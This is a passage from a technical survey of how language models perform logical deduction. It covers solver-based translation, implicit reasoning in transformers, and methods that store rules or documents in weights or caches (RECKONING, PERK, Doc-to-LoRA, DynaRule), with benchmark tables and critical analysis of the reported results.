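A separate program can also do the inference. In LINC, Olausson and colleagues had the model translate each sentence into first-order logic, then passed the formulas to a theorem prover. If the formulas are correct, the prover makes no invalid steps, and it handles long proofs much more easily than a language model does. Training can then focus on translation.

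Small untuned models often translate too poorly for this to work. Zhou and colleagues found that Logic-LM, a similar system that shows the model the solver's error messages and asks for corrections, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Multi-LogiEval from 37.0% to 27.1%. LoGiPT (2023) avoids the separate solver by training the model to write out the solver's steps itself. In the same comparison, LoGiPT gave Llama-3.1-8B its best FOLIO score, 61.7%, but every step was valid in only 5.2% of the model's solutions.

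Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, tuned four models with 3 to 4 billion weights to translate sentences into first-order logic more accurately. ProofWriter's theories come with answers but no first-order formulas in the format the researchers' prover needs, so they had a large language model write the formulas and filtered out those with errors. They added FOLIO's own formulas and trained LoRA adapters on the combined set. Each tuned model first lists the predicates it will use, then writes a formula for each sentence.

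Some translation errors stop the prover, so it returns no label. This happens when a formula has an unmatched parenthesis, or when the model gives the same predicate different numbers of arguments, as in Sees(tiger, mouse) and Sees(mouse). Other errors produce valid formulas with the wrong meaning, and the prover returns a label without warning. If the model uses two names for the same predicate, the label usually becomes Unknown, as with FOLIO's faulty formulas. If the translation dropped the "not" from "White people are not quiet", the label for "Dave is quiet" would change from False to True.

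The results for Qwen3-4B separate the two kinds of failure. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of problems whose formulas ran and the second is the percentage with the right label:

| Dataset | Five examples in the prompt | Tuned | Tuned, in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 42.7 / 35.5 | 95.0 / 92.8 | 96.5 / 94.2 |
| FOLIO | 6.4 / 3.4 | 60.1 / 40.4 | 58.1 / 38.4 |
| ProntoQA (not in training) | 2.8 / 1.2 | 62.2 / 51.6 | 80.6 / 64.4 |
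| ProverQA (not in training) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 64.8 / 40.8 | 70.4 / 43.0 |

Tuning nearly solved the problem on ProofWriter, whose sentences follow a few templates. Almost every set of formulas that ran gave the right label. On FOLIO, 40% of the problems still failed to run, and about a third of those that ran gave a wrong label. Faulty reference formulas in FOLIO may explain part of this, because they served as training examples and helped produce wrong labels. The tuned model's 40.4% is only about two points above what always answering True would score on FOLIO's test set. A practical system could let the model answer directly whenever the solver fails, but it would still miss wrong labels from valid formulas.

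The last column uses what Thatikonda and colleagues call incremental inference, which stops the model after it lists the predicates and then restarts it to write the formulas. In a single pass, a small model sometimes repeats one predicate until it reaches its output limit. Splitting the task raised the ProntoQA score by 13 points for Qwen3-4B but lowered it by 2 points for Qwen2.5-3B.

### Answering without written steps

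Apart from the solver systems, these methods train models to write out their reasoning. It's unclear whether a model could do the same deduction internally. GPT-5.4, for instance, did much worse on *QMFOL* with reasoning switched off. Training on written proofs doesn't seem to improve internal deduction much. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the final answer from a model's internal activations partway through a proof. In FLD problems of 10 to 20 steps, the classifier could read the answer about eight steps before the end, and tuning the model hardly changed that number. They conclude that tuning mainly improved how the models write steps, rather than how early they reach the answer.

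Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, studied what a transformer needs in order to answer without writing out its reasoning. They trained small models from scratch on problems like those in SimpleLogic, with up to 30 predicates and a depth of up to 6. The models had to state whether a statement was provable, either directly or after writing out the forward chaining. The training problems came from the Rule-Priority method and the main test problems from Label-Priority, the same change of distribution under which BERT had failed.

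Three changes made shortcuts less attractive and direct answers more accurate:

- **Near-identical pairs.** The researchers took a provable problem, removed something its proof needed, and added a harmless rule in its place. This made the number of rules almost useless as a clue, cutting its correlation with the label from 0.28 to 0.02.
- **Two-way reading.** In most language models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens. Here, every part of the problem could draw on every other part, so a rule could use a fact that came after it.
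- **Joint training.** Each example trained the model both to answer directly and to write the steps, with neither output visible to the other.

Joint training helped most, adding an average of 18.9 points to direct answers on Label-Priority problems of familiar depth. The paired problems added 7.1 points when combined with joint training, but had no clear effect without it. Without the shortcuts, the model seems to have had too little to learn from until the written steps supplied a better method.

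Even with all three changes, small models remained weak on the new distribution. These are accuracies for direct answers at depth 6, in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

| Layers | Same method as in training | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 53 |
| 4 | 81 | 57 |
| 8 | 95 | 62 |

When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers caught up with written reasoning on Label-Priority problems up to depth 6. Written reasoning was still better at depths 7 to 12, which were not in the training data.

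Layers should matter because a model that uses forward chaining, like the BERT with hand-set weights, needs at least one layer per step. A model could save layers by combining rules before applying them. It could merge "blue people are kind" and "kind people are young" into "blue people are young" in its first layer, and by repeating this it could handle a chain of eight such rules in about three layers. Rules with several conditions are much harder to merge, because the number of possible combinations can grow exponentially. The models' activations fit this account. With one-condition rules, the answer became readable after roughly log₂(depth) layers, but with three-condition rules it became readable only once the number of layers matched the depth.

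Neither strategy explains why direct answers needed so many layers to match written ones on problems of depth 6, and Vompa and Tammet leave this open. Their models also read formal symbols with labels marking conditions and conclusions, whereas large language models first have to work out that structure from English.

### Where stored rules could have helped

These experiments tested the models with the rules in the prompt, so the gains on new datasets are evidence that a learned procedure transfers, but they provide little evidence about stored rules. In two places, though, something stored in the weights may have contributed to the results.

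Clutrr, a dataset about family relationships, is the only one in RuleReasoner's training mix whose rules Liu and colleagues don't class as fictional. A typical rule states how a person is related to their son's grandmother. Rules like this recur from one problem to the next, and the base model knew many family relationships from pretraining. RuleReasoner scored 98.5% when the prompt gave the rules in the order of use, 95.7% when they were shuffled, and 92.5% when irrelevant rules were mixed in. The order of the rules would not affect a model that worked purely from memory, so RuleReasoner was evidently using the rules in its prompt, at least in part. None of the three settings left the rules out, so the results don't show how well it would do without them.

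The other is the set of inference rules in PROOF-R1. A model can usefully memorise "from *A or B* and *not A*, conclude *B*", because the pattern is valid in every theory. Storing such patterns in the weights is part of learning a procedure. But "Kind people are young" holds only in some theories. To test whether a model can reason with that kind of rule from memory, researchers have to train it into the weights and then ask about Charlie without the rule in the prompt.

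## RECKONING and PERK: writing each problem's rules into the weights

RECKONING tests reasoning from memory directly. For each theory, it copies the model, trains the copy on the theory's sentences for a few gradient steps, then asks it a question without the theory in the prompt. After training on the eight sentences about Charlie, Erin and Dave, the prompt would contain only "Is Charlie quiet?". The method then discards the copy and starts again from the original model for the next theory.

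A model that has memorised a sentence may still be unable to reason with it. Chen and colleagues therefore prepare the model by running the whole cycle of memorising and answering on thousands of practice problems, an approach called meta-learning.

### The inner and outer loops

The inner loop does the memorising. Write K for the sentences of one theory, |K| for their number, θ for the model's starting weights, and L(θ̂, k) for the usual next-token loss on a sentence k. The loop begins with a copy of the starting weights, θ̂₀ = θ, and takes N steps:

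θ̂ₙ₊₁ = θ̂ₙ − α∇[(1/|K|) Σₖ L(θ̂ₙ, k)]

Chen and colleagues generally use four steps for questions of up to four hops and five for longer ones. The loop needs the text of the theory but no answers, so it can also run on new theories after training. Each sentence has its own loss, so "Charlie is blue" and the rule about blue people never appear together in the model's input. The model has to combine them when it answers, using whatever the updates stored in the weights.

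The outer loop trains the starting weights. It runs the inner loop on a practice theory, gives the updated model a question x without the theory, and measures the loss on the correct answer y. It then adjusts θ to reduce this loss across many problems:

θ* = argmin_θ E[L_answer(θ̂_N; x, y)]

Here E is the average over problems, and θ̂_N depends on θ through all N inner steps. To adjust θ, the outer loop must compute how a small change in the starting weights would have altered each of those steps. Starting from the trained θ, a few steps on a new theory that resembles the practice theories should produce a model that can answer questions about it.

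A second objective makes the updated model recite the theory after reading the question:

L_total = L_answer(θ̂_N; x, y) + L_recite(θ̂_N; K given x)

The outer loop also learns a separate learning rate for each layer at each inner step. With a single fixed learning rate instead, accuracy on the family-relations dataset CLUTRR fell by about 34 points on average.

### Five-hop answers without the theory in the prompt

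The main experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Chen and colleagues compared RECKONING with the same model fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with the theory in its prompt. They trained both with and without the recitation objective. In this first test, each theory contained only the sentences that the question needed. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs:

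| Model | ProofWriter, 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops | CLUTRR, 2 hops | 4 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.1 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Theory in prompt, no recitation | 98.4 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| Theory in prompt, with recitation | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 96.9 | 90.3 |
| RECKONING, no recitation | 98.3 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
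| RECKONING, with recitation | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 94.8 |

So a small model can answer five-hop questions almost perfectly with every fact and rule in its weights. The comparison with putting them in the prompt is much less informative on ProofWriter, because the five-hop scores of 99.8% and 99.6% differ by about ten questions out of 5,175 and both models have almost no room to improve.

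The question-only scores are surprisingly high for a test with three labels. A model trained with random, irrelevant sentences got exactly the same scores on ProofWriter, which suggests that both models learned the same shortcut, perhaps always giving the most common answer or using the word "not" as a clue. Either way, the baseline for ProofWriter scores in this experiment is about 64%, not the 33% expected from random guessing.

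Without recitation, RECKONING and the in-context model both average 95.5% over the six columns of Chen and colleagues' table, although they write that RECKONING without recitation does worse than the in-context model with or without it. Recitation adds 2.8 points to RECKONING and 1.8 to the in-context model.

The RECKONING model trained without recitation had hardly memorised the text. On five-hop theories, its loss on the sentences was still 10.74 after the inner loop, compared with 0.167 for the model that had to recite them. Yet it answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, far more than it could have from the question alone. The gradient steps must therefore have put the necessary information into the weights in a form that a model trained only to answer questions could use without being able to reproduce the sentences.

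### Adding the distractors back

Giving a model only the necessary sentences helps it a lot, because choosing them requires knowing the proof. Chen and colleagues also tested their models on ProofWriter with all the distractors included, an average of seven per question. They changed the recitation objective so that the models had to recite only the relevant sentences.

RECKONING scored 82.5% on average across the three depths, and the in-context model scored 70.9%. RECKONING closed about half the gap between the question-only baseline and a perfect score, while the in-context model closed about a fifth. RECKONING recited exactly the right sentences for 73.6% of the questions, compared with 49.4% for the in-context model. Without the recitation objective, RECKONING's accuracy here was about 18 points lower, no better than with random facts.

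This may be mainly a weakness of GPT-2 rather than of in-context reasoning, as the paper presents it. Standard ProofWriter theories always include distractors, and the T5 models that Tafjord and colleagues trained handle them with little difficulty. Those models are larger than the small GPT-2 and, unlike GPT-2, process their input in both directions.

Chen and colleagues repeated the five-hop test with GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, using LoRA to save memory. RECKONING scored 70.2% and the in-context model 65%, which they take as a sign that RECKONING's advantage holds for larger models. However, RECKONING had scored 84.0% with the small model on the same task, about 14 points higher, and the larger model's in-context score is barely above the question-only baseline. The larger models hardly learned the task, so their results are a poor basis for conclusions about scale.

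### CLUTRR's unstated family rules

Unlike ProofWriter, *CLUTRR* does not include its rules in the text. Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) wrote a fixed set of rules about how family relations combine, and a program used them to generate families. Each story states some of the relations, and the model has to work out another. Given that Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, the model should answer that Jim is Bob's grandfather, but the story does not state that a parent's father is a grandfather.

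The names change from story to story, but the rules stay the same. During training, a model sees every rule but only some of the ways of combining them. RECKONING used CLUTRR-SG, a version of CLUTRR from *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers* (2020). It measures a problem's difficulty by the number of relations in the family graph. The input is bare facts such as "C is H's father" instead of a story.

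RECKONING's inner loop therefore memorises only the facts about one family. The rules have to be in the starting weights already, either from pretraining or from the roughly 90,000 training questions at each depth. The in-context model also holds the rules in its weights, but it reads the facts about each new family in its prompt and needs no retraining between families. This is close to sense (c) from the first section, a fixed set of memorised rules applied to new facts. GPT-2 used this way scored 98.1% at two hops and 90.3% at six. But the model learned the rules from thousands of questions with answers, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could apply them after only reading sentences that state them.

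General knowledge of families is not quite enough for CLUTRR. One six-hop example in the RECKONING paper has these facts:

- S is B's father, and J is S's daughter.
- Z is J's aunt, and H is Z's son.
- C is H's father, and D is C's father.

The question is how D and B are related, and the label is "grandfather". That is right if C is a brother of one of B's parents and Z is an aunt by marriage. But if Z is the sibling of B's parent, D is her father-in-law, not B's grandfather. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) identifies four such combinations of step-relations and in-laws for which CLUTRR gives an answer that real kinship does not determine. The rules listed in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022) also count a spouse's child as one's own, so they do not allow for stepchildren. A model with a near-perfect score has probably learned some of these conventions from the training answers.

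The facts alone also give some clue to the answer. A model given them without the question scored between 29% and 36%, probably because the two people the question asks about are the only ones who appear just once in the facts.

RECKONING's lead is more substantial on CLUTRR than on ProofWriter. At six hops, its accuracy was 94.8% against 90.3%, a difference of about 395 questions out of 8,788. Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions of a single length and tested them on 2 to 10 hops. Both methods became less accurate on chains longer than those in training, but RECKONING stayed ahead on every test. Its largest leads were 15 points after training on two hops, 30 after four and 10 after six.

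Longer chains also needed more memorising. Taking six inner steps instead of one raised accuracy by 5.9 points on two-hop questions, 42.3 on four-hop and 34.7 on six-hop. A long chain depends on every fact in it, so it fails if the model has stored even one badly.

These scores aren't comparable with results on CLUTRR's written stories, where a model must first extract the relations from the text. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a system that solved every story of 5 to 10 relations when it received the family graph, but not when it had to read the story. The same paper cites another method, which learns the family rules from a model's written reasoning and repairs steps that break them. This method reached 75% with GPT-5.4 on stories of 8 to 10 relations.

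### Three FOLIO questions

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on FOLIO to see whether RECKONING works on text written by people. They compared it with two much larger OpenAI models, which they prompted without fine-tuning:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RECKONING (GPT-2) | 54.9 |
| GPT-2, premises in prompt | 53.3 |
| GPT-3.5, eight examples | 52.9 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 45.1 |
| ChatGPT, eight examples | 42.6 |
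| ChatGPT, no examples | 40.0 |

The paper gives the number of test questions for ProofWriter and CLUTRR but not for FOLIO. The FOLIO number was almost certainly 204, the size of the public validation set at the time. *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias* (2023) lists FOLIO's original split as 1,004 training, 204 validation and 227 test examples and notes that the test set was unavailable. It was still unavailable in October 2023, when Olausson and colleagues published LINC, five months after RECKONING first appeared. The scores also fit a set of 204 questions, since 112 correct answers give 54.9%, 108 give 52.9% and 92 give 45.1%. No whole number of correct answers out of 227 gives 54.9% or 45.1%.

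RECKONING and the in-context GPT-2 differ by 1.6 points, or about three of the 204 questions. That is less than the standard error of either score, which is about 3.5 points. Olausson and colleagues also found faults in 22 of the validation items. If Chen and colleagues used these questions to choose the best checkpoint, as they generally did with validation data, both GPT-2 scores may be slightly too high.

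The paper states that RECKONING beats the larger models by 12 points when they see no examples and by 7 when they see eight, but these margins match its lead over the two models' average score. Its lead over the better model, GPT-3.5, is 9.8 points without examples and 2.0 points with eight, and the 2.0-point lead amounts to only four questions. RECKONING was also trained on FOLIO, while the larger models saw at most eight examples. RoBERTa, which was trained on FOLIO too but read the premises in its input, scored 62.1% on the test set in the original FOLIO paper. So FOLIO provides no good evidence that storing the premises in the weights helps.

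### What carries over to the next theory

After the outer loop, the starting weights θ* and the learned step sizes stay fixed. They carry over to every new theory, along with any general skill in drawing inferences and, for CLUTRR, the family rules. The outer loop prepares the model to memorise, but the model still has to memorise each theory separately, because the inner loop always begins from θ* and the method discards the updated weights afterwards. RECKONING therefore relearns a rule such as "Kind people are young" for every ProofWriter theory that contains it.

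With this method, a model could in principle store a rulebook in its weights once and read new facts from the prompt. For example, it could store the tax code and read each taxpayer's details. Chen and colleagues did not test this; their ProofWriter experiments always put facts and rules into the weights together.

To measure the cost, Chen and colleagues used an artificial task in which the model reads 1,016 tokens of random letters and names the most frequent letter. These are the times in seconds on one graphics card:

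| Method | One question | 18 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text in prompt | 0.19 | 2.04 |
| RECKONING, one inner step | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| RECKONING, four inner steps | 0.97 | 1.48 |

With four steps, RECKONING was five times slower for a single question but faster for 18 questions, the number that share a theory in ProofWriter. If the times grow linearly with the number of questions, they are equal at about eleven questions.

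However, the in-context model reread the whole text for every question. A key-value cache would have let it read the text once, but the paper notes in a footnote that the experiment didn't use one. RECKONING's times imply that each extra question takes 0.02 to 0.03 seconds once the text is stored. If the same held for an in-context model with a cache, 18 questions would take roughly 0.6 to 0.7 seconds. RECKONING takes about as long with one step and more than twice as long with four, so its reported speed advantage probably disappears under normal conditions.

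RECKONING also needs a full set of updated weights for each theory in use. At 32-bit precision, that is about half a gigabyte for the small GPT-2, and it would be 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

### PERK's adapter for each text

*PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) kept the two loops but reduced the computing resources they need enough to handle longer texts and larger models. It freezes the original model, and both loops train only a LoRA adapter. The inner loop writes a text into the adapter, and the outer loop learns a good starting point for the adapter's weights. Unlike RECKONING's full objective, PERK's outer loss has no separate term for reciting the text.

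PERK splits a long text into segments of about 256 tokens and trains the model on them as a batch. Because the model never has to read the whole text at once, the text can be longer than its context window. Numbers on the segments preserve their order when it matters. A small network, trained in the outer loop, sets how much each token counts in the memorising loss.

The largest saving in training memory comes from the outer loop. Write φₙ for the adapter's weights after n inner steps. By the chain rule, the gradient for the starting point is the gradient at the end of the inner loop multiplied by one matrix for each step:

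∇L = (∂L/∂φ_N) · J_{N−1} · … · J₀, with Jₙ = I − αHₙ

I is the identity matrix, and Hₙ contains the second derivatives of the memorising loss, which measure how the gradient changes as the weights move. Computing each J requires keeping the whole calculation of that step in memory. PERK runs all four inner steps but computes the outer gradient through only the last one or two. On the easiest task, accuracy stayed at 100% when two of the four steps were left out of the outer gradient, and fell to 98.8% with three left out and 92.4% with all four left out.

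RECKONING ran out of memory on texts of 2,000 tokens, even on a graphics card with 93 gigabytes. With truncation, PERK could train on texts of 8,000 tokens.

PERK uses adapters of rank 256, so for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix it trains 512,000 numbers, about half as many as full fine-tuning. Rank 16 would need only 32,000, and it worked nearly as well in a test on short texts. On questions that combine three facts, rank 16 reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for rank 256 and 48.6% for a model with the text in its prompt.

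### Long texts, but no explicit rules

Chen, Romanou and colleagues tested PERK on long texts, where the main difficulty is finding a few relevant facts among thousands of irrelevant words, rather than on ProofWriter, FOLIO or CLUTRR. In one set of tasks, they scattered sentences such as "John moved to the garden" and "John dropped the apple there" through unrelated web documents, and the model had to say where the apple was. Other tasks used student records or Wikipedia-style questions like those in HotpotQA, whose answers require information from two documents.

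They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on texts of 8,000 tokens, with the text either in the prompt or in a PERK adapter. GPT-4.1 received four worked examples instead of fine-tuning. The figures are accuracies in per cent, at 8,000 tokens except in the last column:

| Model | One fact | Three facts | HotpotQA | Average of eight tasks | Average at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompt | 76.1 | 37.5 | 24.4 | 57.6 | 41.7 |
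| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PERK | 99.0 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 97.5 | 39.4 | 42.4 | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PERK | 100 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 78.2 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1, prompt | 91.4 | 54.9 | 72.4 | 75.1 | 69.0 |

PERK improved both Qwen models, and the smaller one with PERK beat the larger one without it. PERK's advantage grew when the texts were longer than those in training. GPT-4.1 scored slightly below the larger PERK model on average, though it was well ahead on HotpotQA and the PERK models had been trained on the same kind of tasks.

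PERK's advantage comes partly from depending less on where the relevant text appears. In another task, the relevant document always appeared in one part of the text during training and in a different part during testing. The in-context model's accuracy fell almost to zero because it had learned to rely on the document's position, while PERK's hardly changed. When the document stayed at the beginning or the end in both training and testing, the in-context model did better than PERK.

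These results extend RECKONING's finding about distractors to newer and larger models, but the stored texts contain facts and no general if-then rules. As in CLUTRR, the rules stay implicit. The model has to learn from pretraining or the practice problems that an apple is where John dropped it. PERK therefore provides little evidence about whether a model can memorise an unfamiliar rule such as "Kind people are young" and then use it.

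### The price of one more text

PERK still has to train an adapter for every new text before it can answer. With 8,000 tokens, this took 1.9 seconds and 35.2 gigabytes of memory, or 8.5 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes when it processed the segments in smaller groups. The in-context model needed fewer resources for short texts, but its requirements rose faster with length. At 64,000 tokens it needed 32.6 seconds and 55.7 gigabytes, whereas PERK needed 11.4 seconds and 19.6 gigabytes. At 128,000 tokens the in-context model ran out of memory, and PERK finished in 20.9 seconds.

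On questions about a single fact, PERK's accuracy with the smaller Qwen model also fell, from 95.3% at 32,000 tokens to 61.4% at that length. GPT-4.1 scored 69.4%. The timings used a standard generation pipeline from the software company Hugging Face. Software designed for fast inference might narrow the gap, and a cache would again help the in-context model when several questions share a text.

These savings don't apply to a ProofWriter theory of a few hundred tokens, because a prompt that short takes little compute to process, and gradient steps add compute for each new theory. Single-pass encoding, as in Doc-to-LoRA, avoids those steps by using a hypernetwork to produce the adapter.

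The same research group has since used the two loops to store reasoning instead of source texts. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took eight attempted solutions to a maths or science problem, trained an adapter on all of them, and had the adapted model solve the problem without the attempts in its prompt. On problems where all eight attempts gave wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 10.6 points higher this way than with the best method that put the attempts in its prompt.

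Training one adapter on all the attempts worked better than training eight separate adapters and taking a majority vote, which lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. This suggests that gradient updates can combine partial results from different texts. But memorising the attempts and then answering took about four times as much computation as answering with them in the prompt. On the problems where every attempt was wrong, the same model also scored 4.9 points higher when it ignored the attempts and reasoned at length.

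## Doc-to-LoRA and DynaRule: storing new text or rules without retraining for each problem

RECKONING and PERK run gradient steps on every new text. Doc-to-LoRA and DynaRule, both from 2026, do all their training in advance, so a new text needs only a pass through a trained network. Doc-to-LoRA turns a document into a LoRA adapter, which puts its content into the weights. DynaRule turns each rule into a pair of vectors and places them in the key-value cache, so the rules stay outside the weights, but the model no longer receives them as text.

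### A network that writes adapters

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, start from a technique called context distillation. A model with a document in its prompt acts as the teacher, and a copy without the document is the student. The student learns to give the teacher's answers, which forces the document's content into its weights. Ordinary context distillation trains a new student for every document. Doc-to-LoRA trains a hypernetwork H, with weights φ, that produces the student's adapter directly from the document c:

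min_φ E[ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H_φ(c)}(y | x) ) ]

Here x is a question about the document, y is the teacher's answer, and E averages over many documents and questions. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only if they match. The base model's weights θ never change. For the theory about Charlie, the teacher would be the base model with the eight sentences in its prompt, and the student would learn the teacher's reasoning errors too.

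The hypernetwork produces an adapter as follows:

1. The base model reads the document, and the hypernetwork takes the vectors that each layer computes for each token.
2. For each layer, eight learned queries attend to these vectors and summarise them as eight new vectors, however long the document is.
3. Each new vector becomes one row of A and one column of B, which gives that layer an adapter of rank 8.
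4. The base model answers questions with the adapter added and only the question in its prompt.

The training data had about 3.2 million texts from several question-answering datasets and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gemma-3-12B wrote ten questions for each web text, and the base model, Gemma-2-2B, answered them with the text in its prompt. Training took about five days on eight H200 graphics cards. Every new base model needs its own hypernetwork.

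After that, making an adapter is fast. On long documents from 2WikiMultihopQA, Doc-to-LoRA made one in 0.2 seconds, while ordinary context distillation with 25 generated questions took 465 seconds and produced less accurate answers. In a simpler experiment, a hypernetwork trained on texts of at most 256 tokens stored a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The base model, Gemma-2-2B, recalled the number almost perfectly, although it can read only 8,000 tokens at once.

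### Where the adapter falls short of the text

Charakorn and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. The last column shows how much of the base model's score remained when an adapter replaced the text:

| Test | What the questions involve | Score with text in prompt (%) | Share kept by Doc-to-LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Finding a phrase in a passage | 86.9 | 81.4 |
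| ROPES | Applying background knowledge to a situation | 74.6 | 90.6 |
| DROP | Counting, adding and comparing | 45.4 | 65.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Combining facts from several articles | 33.9 | 85.7 |
| QASPER | Questions about research papers | 38.4 | 53.4 |
| MultiFieldQA | Long documents of several kinds | 39.4 | 48.1 |

ROPES comes closest to a test of rules. Each passage describes a general relationship, such as a cause and its effect, and a particular situation. The model then answers questions about what follows, but it can often guess the answer without the passage. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B scored 35.6% on ROPES with no passage and 57.1% with the passage in its prompt. It kept 62% of its score without the passage, which makes Doc-to-LoRA's 90.6% less impressive.

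Zhong and colleagues also built a different hypernetwork, CLIK, and retrained Doc-to-LoRA on the same data for comparison. These are word-overlap scores in per cent, with an instruction to output only the answer:

| What Qwen3-4B had | SQuAD | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 15.1 | 15.5 | 20.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 29.6 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| CLIK adapter | 46.3 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
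| Text in prompt | 71.1 | 47.5 | 65.2 |

On SQuAD, where one fact is usually enough, CLIK recovered 56% of the benefit of having the text. On the two multi-hop tests, it recovered 43% and 18%. Doc-to-LoRA did worse on those two tests than the model with no text, though wordiness probably explains part of this. Its SQuAD answers contained 79% of the reference words on average, compared with 90% for a model with the text, but they included so many other words that precision was only 20%. The retraining data had no instructions to be brief.

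Derehag (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, examined the original system's wrong answers. Gemma-2-2B scored 75.5% with one SQuAD passage in the adapter, compared with 88.2% with the passage in its prompt. When the model answered a question correctly from the prompt but incorrectly from the adapter, 46% of the wrong answers were the right answer to another question about the same passage. The adapter had stored material from the passage but had not reliably linked it to the right question. Such errors would be serious for rules, because a model that has stored "blue", "kind" and "young" but confuses which leads to which can't infer "Charlie is young" from "Charlie is blue".

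Combining adapters causes a bigger problem. Doc-to-LoRA splits long documents into chunks, makes an adapter for each and adds them together. Every adapter then affects every answer, whether or not its text is relevant. Derehag tested this with eight documents, only one of which contained the answer:

| What Gemma-2-2B had | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| All eight texts in the prompt | 87.0 |
| Only the relevant adapter | 74.0 |
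| All eight adapters, scaled down | 30.1 |
| All eight adapters | 19.8 |

*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports a milder version of this with adapters made by gradient training. On questions about long stories, several adapters that each held part of the text did worse than a single adapter, for all four base models. So a rulebook with a separate adapter for each rule would probably work badly, but making one adapter from all the rules might avoid the problem. In Derehag's test on user preferences, a single adapter made from all of a user's notes did as well as the notes in text form (39.1% and 39.0%), while separate adapters added together scored 27.4%.

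An adapter can also interfere with answers to unrelated questions. When Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant", the base model scored 20.1% with that sentence in its prompt and 9.6% with it in an adapter. The hypernetwork was trained only on questions about the stored text, which they suspect is why its adapters interfere with other questions. Adapters also don't always make answering faster. In Derehag's measurements with four documents per user, Gemma-2-2B was 17% slower with adapters than with the text in its prompt when it handled one request at a time, and 9% faster when it handled 16 at a time.

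### Internalizer and the value of reciting a text

In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work of this kind had 14 billion. To save computation, they trained most of the hypernetwork on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights. They then gave it new input and output layers for the large model and continued training for about three days on 64 H200 GPUs.

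The training task is to recite a document stored in the adapter when the prompt contains only "Reproduce the document." On unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's most probable next token was correct 84.9% of the time. The base model without an adapter scored 63.4%, because much of any text is predictable from what comes before.

Accuracy fell as documents got longer. On documents like those in training, it was 92.6% at 256 tokens and 80.2% at 4,096. At 8,192 tokens, accuracy was barely better with the adapter than without it, and at 16,384 it was much worse (24.6% with the adapter and 65.4% without).

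The 84.9% is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text before each one, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong, so it doesn't mean the model could write out 84.9% of a document from memory. If errors were spread evenly and independently, only about 19% of ten-token stretches would have none. In practice, errors cluster on hard tokens such as names and numbers, which often matter most. In "Kind people are young", a model can guess "are" from grammar, but only the last word shows whether it has stored the rule.

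Even perfect recitation would be weak evidence of reasoning. When a model recites a theory, the opening words of each sentence cue the rest, but to answer "Is Charlie quiet?" the model has to find the relevant rules without such cues. Recitation isn't necessary for reasoning either, since RECKONING could answer five-hop questions about theories it could hardly reproduce.

Devine and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction "is not itself an application", and they report no question-answering or reasoning tests. They plan to train the hypernetwork on such tasks next. *SHINE* (2026) already trains its hypernetwork first on reconstruction and then on question answering.

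Some hypernetworks store procedures instead of facts. *LatentSkill* (2026) converts the written skill files that AI agents normally read in their prompts into adapters, and Devine and colleagues note that these adapters outperformed the same files in the prompt. This is closer to storing rules, though following a procedure is a different test from proving what follows from a theory. In Kim, Lu and colleagues' *HYPERTHINK* (2026), the hypernetwork stores no rules, since it reads only the question and adjusts the model to answer with less written reasoning.

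### DynaRule's rules in the cache

When adapters are added together, the model cannot ignore the irrelevant ones. Attention lets the model ignore irrelevant information because it draws mainly on the values whose keys match the current query. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this selectivity in DynaRule.

A separate, frozen embedding model converts each rule into two vectors, a key and a value. The key represents the whole rule, and the value represents only its conclusion, such as "they are kind" in "If someone is blue then they are kind". If the key represented only the condition, two rules with the same condition would have the same key.

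Two trained matrices in each layer, W_K and W_V, convert these vectors to the form that the language model uses, and DynaRule puts them into the key-value cache beside those of the prompt. A third matrix, W_Q, produces the queries that look up rules. Write K̃ for the keys of the rules and Q̃ for these queries, K and Q for the ordinary keys and queries of the prompt, and D for the length of the vectors. The attention weights are then

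softmax([ Q̃K̃ᵀ/√D | QKᵀ/√D ]),

so the rules and the prompt compete for the same attention.

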